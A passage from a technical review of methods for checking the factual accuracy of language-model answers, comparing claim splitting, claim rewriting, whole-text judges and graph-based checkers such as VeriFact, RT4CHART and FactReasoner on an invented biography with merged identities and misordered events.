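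Claimify's standard, like the definition of a cross-claim error, depends on what readers take a text to mean. Readers of a merged biography are sure that the Ruth Varga who wrote the novel also ran Tarn Meters, so Claimify would detect no ambiguity and would extract the claim that "Ruth Varga" wrote the novel. A molecular rewrite would add "the chief executive" only if the model happened to have information about two women with that name.

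The same study measures missing context by its effect on the verdict. A program adds as much context as possible to each claim, searches the web separately for the original and the expanded version, and compares the results. "John Smith supports government regulations" might fail because a search finds him opposing the regulation of AI, while the original sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim that the court helped secure Bush's presidency through its decision on the Florida recount needs no added context, because only one court fits.

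The test used answers from Microsoft Copilot, four extraction methods and two search engines. Between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims got opposite verdicts with and without the added context. For another 7.0% to 9.8%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original claim didn't support the fuller one. For instance, a page about a building architect called John Miller might support the claim that "Miller has been described as an architect", although the original text was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Biographies that merge two people pass fact checks in the same way. Claimify did best, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and about a fifth of its claims still had one of these problems.

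### Lost conditions and links

Unclear names and pronouns account for less than half of the missing context. For *VeriFact*, four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from the answers of two language models, and found 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete facts, 38% were ambiguous about who or what they described, while 51% were missing a condition. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% or more if people stopped buying it as jewellery. SAFE extracted the fall in price but left out the condition.

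VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE.

1. It extracts facts as SAFE does.
2. Three language models look for incomplete facts. A program also lists the words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted facts, and the models decide whether these words express a missing relation of time or cause.
3. A model completes the incomplete facts and writes a new fact for each missing relation.
4. Another model checks every fact against the results of a Google search.

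On a test set with human-written facts, 22.5% of VeriFact's facts were incomplete, compared with 41.7% for the next-best method. The number of missing relations per answer was 0.76 with VeriFact and 1.22 with SAFE. These results probably make VeriFact look better than it is, because GPT-4o did the counting with the same prompts that VeriFact uses to find faults, and it is also one of VeriFact's three fault-finders. A version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still had the lowest share of incomplete facts, at 26.3%.

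When annotators completed the incomplete facts by hand, 24.9% of the verdicts changed. The number of supported facts fell sharply and the number of contradicted facts rose, the opposite of what happened with DnDScore. The kind of context added probably explains the difference, since a name helps a checker find evidence for a claim, while a condition gives it something more to test.

VeriFact therefore comes closest to treating the links between statements as claims, but it looks for a link only where the extracted facts leave out words from the answer, such as "making" or "after". The misleading account of Tarn Meters, in which Varga closes a factory and the firm then loses its engineers and its customer, contains no such words, so VeriFact would have nothing to repair.

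### How large a claim should be

Small claims lose context, but a checker can accept a large claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares methods of splitting text into claims on six sets of sentences, passages and whole answers. The table shows some of the results. Macro-F1 averages a method's success on supported and unsupported texts, and a method that makes no mistakes scores 100.

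| Splitting method | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| Small model trained for the study | 8.14 | 71.75 |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91 |

Both extremes did worse than the methods in the middle. DyDecomp, which splits a text only when splitting is predicted to help the checker, often left long answers nearly whole. On answers from Microsoft Copilot, it accepted 93.7% of the supported ones but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. The model trained for the study accepted 61.1% and caught 50.0%, which is more balanced but only slightly better than guessing. The methods also differ in other ways, such as which model does the splitting, so the number of claims can't explain all of the difference in results.

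Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, find that the benefit of splitting a claim into parts depends on the evidence. They split 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the relevant sentences in news articles. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then classified each rumour as true or false.

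| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row is clearly better than the first, and it needed both correct verdicts and matching evidence from people. When a model's own verdicts replaced the correct ones, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These two scores apparently come from a smaller part of the data, so they are only roughly comparable with the table. In a second collection of claims, where the model got the parts without verdicts and with all the evidence repeated, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. In a third, on COVID-19, splitting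 made no clear difference. These results fit the finding of Eliav and colleagues that splitting helps when a model also has to match each part with its evidence.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a cautious program, which often answers "unverified", passes on fewer errors than one that gives definite but wrong answers. Their scores don't clearly support this. With matching evidence, the cautious program led to a score of 0.584 and the bolder one to 0.596, and the cautious program's results varied by about 0.12 between runs.

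A strong model that is given the evidence may not need claims to be split. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues found that direct checking had an F1 of 86.2, slightly above TriQua's 85.9 and well above VeriScore's 83.6. With a smaller model from the same family, the gap between direct checking and TriQua grew to 4 points. TriQua rejected more true claims than direct checking did, because a single failed part makes the whole claim fail. The test didn't include searching for evidence, where searching with short claims may find more relevant pages.

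### Errors that rewriting can expose

These studies show how context affects the verdict on a claim, but only some of their results apply to cross-claim errors. The next table is therefore based mostly on reasoning. It applies careful rewriting to altered versions of the Varga story and assumes the checker has good sources.

| Error in the text | Claim after rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It merges the chief executive with the novelist | Ruth Varga, the chief executive of Tarn Meters, published her first novel in 2016. | Not supported, so the checker finds the error |
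| It describes an old job as current | Varga was chief executive of Tarn Meters in 2020. | Not supported, so the checker finds the error |
| It gives a false cause with "because" | Varga left Tarn Meters because it was losing money. | Not supported, so the checker finds the error |
| It implies a false order or cause | Tarn Meters lost its largest customer. | Supported, so the checker misses the error |
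| It leaves out the firm's losses | Tarn Meters' sales rose in each of the three years after Varga became chief executive. | Supported, so the checker misses the error |
| It gives two leaving dates | Varga, the chief executive of Tarn Meters, left in 2017. (A second claim gives 2019.) | Each has support in a different source, so the checker misses the error |

The result for merged people has the most direct evidence, which comes from tests on ambiguous names, but it still depends on the rewriter choosing the description that a reader would choose. Even then, the claim is only marked "not supported", as a true but little-known fact about the chief executive would be. D-FActScore has a similar weakness, but it assigns claims to people in groups, so a single claim can't easily be assigned to the wrong person. VeriFact's counts of recovered relations partly support the result for stated causes.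 None of the studies tested these methods on reordered stories or on texts that contradict themselves.

A rewriter could catch the false order by rewriting the claim as "Tarn Meters lost its largest customer after Varga became chief executive". It would have to infer "after" from the order of the sentences, which the methods in this family don't do. Molecular facts add only details that identify the subject, and VeriFact starts from words that the extraction dropped. DoveScore checks the order separately.

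Rewriting claims can't restore a fact that the text leaves out, but the VeriFact study measures omissions separately. Its benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions from real users, each with a list of reference facts. Recall is the share of those facts that an answer contains. When asked why the United States had no official language, one model confirmed that it had none but never explained why. Its answer had a precision of 100% and a recall of 33.7%.

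Recall is too coarse to detect a misleading omission because it counts every reference fact equally. With a list of 70 facts, leaving out Tarn's losses would lower recall by 1.4 percentage points. Low recall is also normal. GPT-4o had the highest overall recall of the 12 models tested, 52.4%, but only 16.5% on questions from Reddit, where the reference facts came from people's answers.

When a text contradicts itself, rewriting its claims can make the score harder to interpret. If the text wrongly gives 2017 as Varga's leaving date and the rewriter adds "who left in 2017" to five other claims, one mistake becomes six unsupported claims. Adding dates can also remove a false alarm, such as the one over Tarn's two employee counts. This would help a program that compares claims with one another, but none of these methods does that.

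## Checking the text as a whole

Rewriting a claim adds context, but the checker still judges the claim alone. A second group of methods considers several claims together, or the relations between claims and evidence. The simplest method gives the entire text to a language model and asks for one verdict. Others build a graph that links claims to evidence or to one another. A short invented text helps compare what each method can find.

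> Ruth Varga became chief executive of Tarn Meters in 2015. She published her first novel in 2016. Tarn lost its largest customer. Varga left the firm in 2017.

In fact, a different Ruth Varga wrote the novel, Tarn lost the customer in 2014, and the chief executive left in 2019. Only the last of the four claims is false on its own. With good sources, checking each claim separately gives the text a score of 3/4, because it catches the wrong departure date but misses that the text treats two people as one and puts events in the wrong order.

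### Giving one model the whole text

A whole-text judge is a language model that reads the entire text, with or without its sources, and gives one verdict or score. It receives the sentences in their original order, with each "she" still near the name it refers to, so it has information that splitting removes. If the prompt includes Tarn's records, the model can compare 2014 with 2015 and detect that the text puts the loss of the customer after the appointment. If the prompt includes pages about both women, the model can detect that the text uses "she" to combine their lives. But models don't always use the information they have, as the judges' low scores on MontageLie showed.

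The judge's success also depends on which sources it receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the answer. Adding the source raised the judge's score by 0.21 on average when the evidence lay entirely outside, and lowered it by 0.10 when the evidence lay entirely inside. The losses occurred in two sets of translations from English, so they may not apply to other texts. The gain makes sense for Tarn, since a judge can't know when the customer left without the records, though it needs only the text to notice two different leaving dates.

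*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares judging an answer as a whole with judging it claim by claim, using recent models including Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The instructions came in four versions. The bad candidates were common misconceptions in one question set, TruthfulQA, and gave only the first half of the correct answers in another, ASQA. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6.

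| Instruction to the judge | Accuracy on misconceptions | Accuracy on half-answers | Tokens per half-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims and check each | 97.5% | 77.8% | 570 |
| Judge the candidate as a whole | 97.0% | 85.0% | 493 |
| Split the reference into claims and check that the candidate covers each | 98.5% | 97.5% | 631 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 90.0% | 852 |

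Everything in a half-answer is true, as in the version of Varga's story that leaves out the firm's losses. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers when it checked only the candidate's claims, 46.5% when it judged the whole answer, and 87% when it split the reference. Reading the whole answer therefore helps catch omissions, but listing what the source contains helps more.

The instructions for whole-answer judging mentioned completeness, but the main instructions for claim splitting didn't. Zhang tried other wordings on smaller samples, including one that asked the claim-splitting judge about completeness, and whole-answer judging still did better for Opus 4.6. But the result depends on a strict standard. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand using a more lenient standard, claim splitting did better for every model.

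*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents a benchmark of answers written from retrieved documents. It reports that a simple whole-text judge performs competitively with purpose-built detectors, although all the detectors have ample room for improvement.

Models miss many more errors in long documents than in short answers like those in Zhang's test. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers* (2026) measured how well models found errors in financial documents using F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct. The average F1 was about 60% for short industry reports, 39% for insurance contracts, 29% for legal documents and under 10% for bond prospectuses. Length may not explain the whole decline, because the document types also differ in other ways. Regulatory documents were an exception at 50%, perhaps because the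 models had seen similar regulations in training.

One plausible reason a whole-text judge overlooks small errors is that nothing makes it examine each sentence, whereas a claim-by-claim checker has to return a verdict on every claim. Another is that a small error barely changes a single overall score. If a judge scored a text from 1 to 5 in proportion to its accuracy, one wrong date among 60 claims would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point.

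### Checking each claim against the whole source

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step system that checks a model's answer against the documents the model used to write it.

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. It compares each claim with overlapping sections of the source, by default 25 sentences long. This is the local check.
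3. It compares each claim with the whole source, using the most relevant section as a hint if the local check found one. This is the global check.
4. The answer passes only if the source supports every claim.

The paper illustrates the global check with a company's rules for a free trial. One claim in the answer is that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. The evidence is spread over three sentences, which limit the extension to the free trial, limit eligibility to new users who have verified their identity, and set the length at seven days. Each section in the example contains two sentences, so no section supports the claim on its own, but the global check confirms it.

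"Global" therefore means the whole source, not the whole answer. In the Varga text, RT4CHART would find that the company's filings contradict the leaving date, and would reject the answer. But it would check the claims about the novel and the lost customer separately and pass both. If someone corrected the date, the text would pass even though it still merged two women and put the customer's departure in the wrong place.

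Yu and colleagues tested the system on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers and summaries, and on RAGTruth-Enhance, a set of 2,675 that they had relabelled. RT4CHART's F1 for detecting faulty answers was 0.776 on the first set and 0.845 on the second. The best existing detector, a commercial one from Vectara, scored 0.424 and 0.724.

RT4CHART's lead looks much smaller against a simpler method. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, the model inside RT4CHART, the source and the answer in a single prompt and asked it to mark the faulty passages. On RAGTruth++, its F1 for detecting faulty answers was 0.727, only 0.049 below the full system. Without the global check, RT4CHART scored 0.740, only slightly better than the single prompt. On the larger set, the global check made no difference to the overall score.

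The single prompt was much worse at locating errors. Its F1 for marking the right words was 0.081, compared with 0.404 for RT4CHART. So when GPT-4o mini read everything at once, it could often tell that an answer contained an error but could rarely locate it.

Changing the model had a larger effect than the global check. With GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth++ rose to 0.887. On the larger set, its F1 fell to 0.795 because only two-thirds of its warnings were correct, although it flagged 99% of the faulty answers.

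### Giving each claim a probability

FactReasoner also begins by splitting the text, replacing pronouns and searching for evidence, but it then calculates a probability for each claim.

1. Each claim starts at 0.5, and each retrieved page at 0.99, or lower if the source is less reliable.
2. A language model decides whether a page supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and how confident it is.
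3. In the fullest version, the model also compares the pages with one another.
4. An algorithm combines these judgements into a probability that each claim is true. A claim counts as supported if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose the model has 0.8 confidence that a business directory supports the claim that Varga left in 2017, and 0.9 confidence that the company's filings contradict it. *FactReasoner* uses the same two numbers in an example. The calculation gives each page one weight if the claim is true and another if it is false. A page that is itself wrong adds the same amount in both cases.

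| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | 0.8 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| Filings | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0864 | 0.1854 |

The probability that the claim is true is 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854), or about 0.32, so the claim fails. In the paper's example, a third page that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, and the claim passes.

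If the model has 0.9 confidence that the novelist's page supports the claim and no page contradicts it, the novel gets a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.108), or about 0.89. The lost customer gets an equally high probability. The graph doesn't link claims to each other, so it doesn't represent who "she" is or what happened first.

Claims can still affect one another indirectly, through the pages. In the simplest version of FactReasoner, the model compares each claim only with the pages found for that claim. A second version compares each claim with the pages found for any of the claims. Suppose a text gives both 2017 and 2019 as Varga's leaving date, and the search finds the directory for one and the filings for the other. The simplest version would count both dates as supported. The second would compare each date with both pages, and if the model's confidence were 0.9 in every comparison,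 both dates would come out at exactly 0.5 and neither would count as supported. This would expose the contradiction, provided the search had found both pages.

The researchers tested FactReasoner on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had labelled each claim. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model, the simplest version had an F1 of 0.71 for identifying supported claims, about the same as FActScore's 0.73, while the second version reached 0.83. Comparing the pages with one another did not improve the result, because most related pages contained the same information. FactReasoner scored about the same as the other methods on four other collections, which had no human labels to show which method was right. Human labels of this kind miss mergers, as in TriQua's test.

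### Using the graph to correct a text

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use FactReasoner's probabilities to correct text. Their system, FactCorrector, gives a second model the original answer, a list of the claims rated false or undecided, and the pages connected to the false ones. The second model rewrites the answer, and FactCorrector keeps the new version only if its factual precision has risen. It repeats the process until precision reaches a chosen level or stops improving.

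For the Varga text, it would change 2017 to 2019. The score would rise from 3/4 to 4/4, and the process would stop. But the text would still credit the chief executive with another woman's novel and imply that the customer left while she was in charge.

The researchers built the VELI5 dataset from 17,522 questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half, which were false on request. On a sample of 200, FactCorrector raised factual precision by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.17 for asking the model to correct the answer from memory and 0.16 for RAC, which corrects each claim using only that claim's evidence.

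FactReasoner measured these gains, and FactCorrector keeps a rewrite only when FactReasoner's score goes up, so the test partly measures how well the system raises its own score. In a small, more independent study, people reviewed 30 answers and judged that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. The researchers also ran FactCorrector on 100 true claims. A separate model judged that 60% to 87% of the rewritten claims kept their meaning, depending on which model did the rewriting. A text therefore needs another check after automatic correction.

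### Linking claims to one another

Some methods connect the claims in a text directly. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation* (2024) presents one called GCA, which needs no outside evidence. It relies on the idea that when a model is asked the same question several times, true facts tend to recur and invented ones tend to vary.

Like TriQua, GCA writes each fact as a triple (subject, relation and object). It joins related triples from the same answer in a graph, and a neural network passes information along the links, so the numbers representing each fact also reflect the facts linked to it. It then compares the facts with those in the model's other answers. To catch errors this comparison misses, it also has a language model reconstruct each triple in three ways. According to *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation*, earlier methods compared facts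 individually and so overlooked how they depend on one another.

The Varga text would produce four triples, such as (Ruth Varga, published, first novel) and (Tarn Meters, lost, largest customer). Three of them name Ruth Varga and three name Tarn Meters. If the model's other answers rarely mentioned a novel, GCA might flag the claim about it. But if the model merged the two women every time, its answers would agree and the merger would look reliable. The graph could make this worse, because joining facts through the shared name "Ruth Varga" repeats the original mistake.

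HRKG-HD, presented in 2026 together with a benchmark called LHD, turns an answer into a graph in which facts can share people, things, or qualifiers such as dates. Dates could help establish the order of events if the text gives them. In the Varga text, the sentence about the customer has no date, so no qualifier would show that it is in the wrong place. A graph could be a good basis for finding cross-claim errors, but it would need a separate node for each of the two women and links that record which event came first.

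### Whether the tests contain cross-claim errors

The tests used to score RT4CHART, FactReasoner and FactCorrector were not designed around true claims that mislead when combined. Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth and marked 3,540 new faulty passages. The most common kinds were unsupported generalisations (39%), errors of number or logic (25%) and inferences presented as facts (18%). In one example, the source reports that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, but the answer gives 100 passengers and 5 crew, an error that a careful claim-by-claim checker can catch. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a system can detect merged identities or false order. AmbigBio and MontageLie are more relevant to those errors.

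Tests with planted errors can also make a judge look better than it is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of medical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. MontageLie's constructed summaries may also make judges look better than they are.

### People's verdicts as the standard

Researchers often validate a whole-text judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same texts. Most summary datasets have only one human label per summary, and their designers assume that people called a summary faithful only if the source supported every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*.

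The collections had no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five open language models judge each sentence. They combined the verdicts in two ways. The strict rule takes the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. The other takes the mean, which is the share of faithful sentences. A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. The researchers then calculated which score correlated better with the human labels for whole summaries.

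On two of the four collections, the mean did better than the minimum for all five models. On HaluEval, the largest, the correlation for the most accurate model was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two, the mean did better for three of the five models. People therefore seem to accept some summaries because most of the sentences are right.

Another possible explanation is that the models' mistakes favoured the mean, since wrongly flagging one sentence drops the minimum to 0 but changes the mean only a little. To test this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The researchers calculated how often a model could be wrong before its mistakes alone would explain the result, and all five models' error rates were below that limit. The annotator also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and judged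 61 of them unfaithful.

This is a problem for anyone who uses these labels to choose a checker. Suppose one judge misses a wrong date in a ten-sentence summary and another reports it. If the annotators missed it too, the first judge will agree with them and the second will lose a point. Zhang, Feng and Zhou conclude that agreement with human labels measures how closely a judge imitates people, not how well it applies the strict definition.

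The study can't show how people respond to cross-claim errors, because the minimum and the mean both come from verdicts on separate sentences and can't represent a merger or a false order. The researchers audited summaries that people had accepted and models had rejected. Cross-claim errors should be more common in the opposite group, where people rejected a summary although the source supports each sentence. Checking that group would be an easy way to find natural examples.

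People also have trouble judging answers without checking each part. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimated that participants had a 54% chance of correctly rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 31% for a long one and 25% for a short one. Results can also depend heavily on how strict the instructions are. In the study of medical notes, the share of notes with something worth reporting rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when the researchers changed the standard.

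Asking a narrower question, such as Chiang and Lee's about how many people a paragraph describes, seems to give a better standard. Another option is to build the error into the text, as MontageLie does, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression.

### Cost, explanations and using both methods

The methods differ greatly in how many judgements a language model has to make. The table gives the number for a biography with 31 claims, assuming that a search returns three pages per claim and no page appears twice. It leaves out the work of splitting the text and searching. The RT4CHART figure is based on a source of 100 sentences, which the method's default settings divide into six sections.

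| Method | Judgements | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text judge | 1 | One verdict or score |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 31 | A verdict on each claim |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own pages | 93 | A probability for each claim |
| RT4CHART | 217 | A verdict on each claim, with the relevant passage |
| FactReasoner, each claim with every page | 2,883 | A probability for each claim |
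| FactReasoner, also comparing pages | about 11,500 | A probability for each claim |

The judgements differ in cost. A whole-text judge reads the entire source once, while RT4CHART's global check reads it once per claim. RT4CHART still cost only about one US cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. FactReasoner's larger versions would usually need fewer judgements than the table shows, because several claims often lead to the same page.

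The whole-text judge costs the least to run but gives the least explanation. From a score of 2 out of 5, an editor can't tell whether to correct a date or separate the facts about two women with the same name. A claim-by-claim checker identifies the claim that failed and can show the evidence, so an editor can confirm the verdict in a minute. But when an error arises only from the combination of claims, no single claim fails, so the checker can't show where the error is.

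Each method misses errors that the other can find, so there is a good case for running both. A whole-text judge adds one judgement to the 31 checks of a biography. In the Varga text, the claim checks would find the wrong leaving date, and the judge might find the merger and the false order. The judge would probably do better with specific questions, such as how many people the text describes, when a reader would think the customer left, and whether any two statements conflict. The answers would also show the editor where to look.

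Asking these questions separately from the claim checks may work better. When Zhang's judges split both the candidate and the reference in one prompt, Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising partial answers than when it split only the reference, and it used a third more tokens. Corrections to single claims should come before the whole-text reading, because a program that rewrites a text to fix a date may also change sentences that were right.

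Running both methods produces more false alarms than running either alone. If the claim checks wrongly flag 10% of sound texts, the judge wrongly flags 14%, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of sound texts will receive at least one warning. An editor can handle these warnings more easily if the two results stay separate. If all of a text's claims pass but the judge reports that two people may have been merged into one, the editor knows to compare the sources on that point. Averaging the results into a single score would hide that detail.
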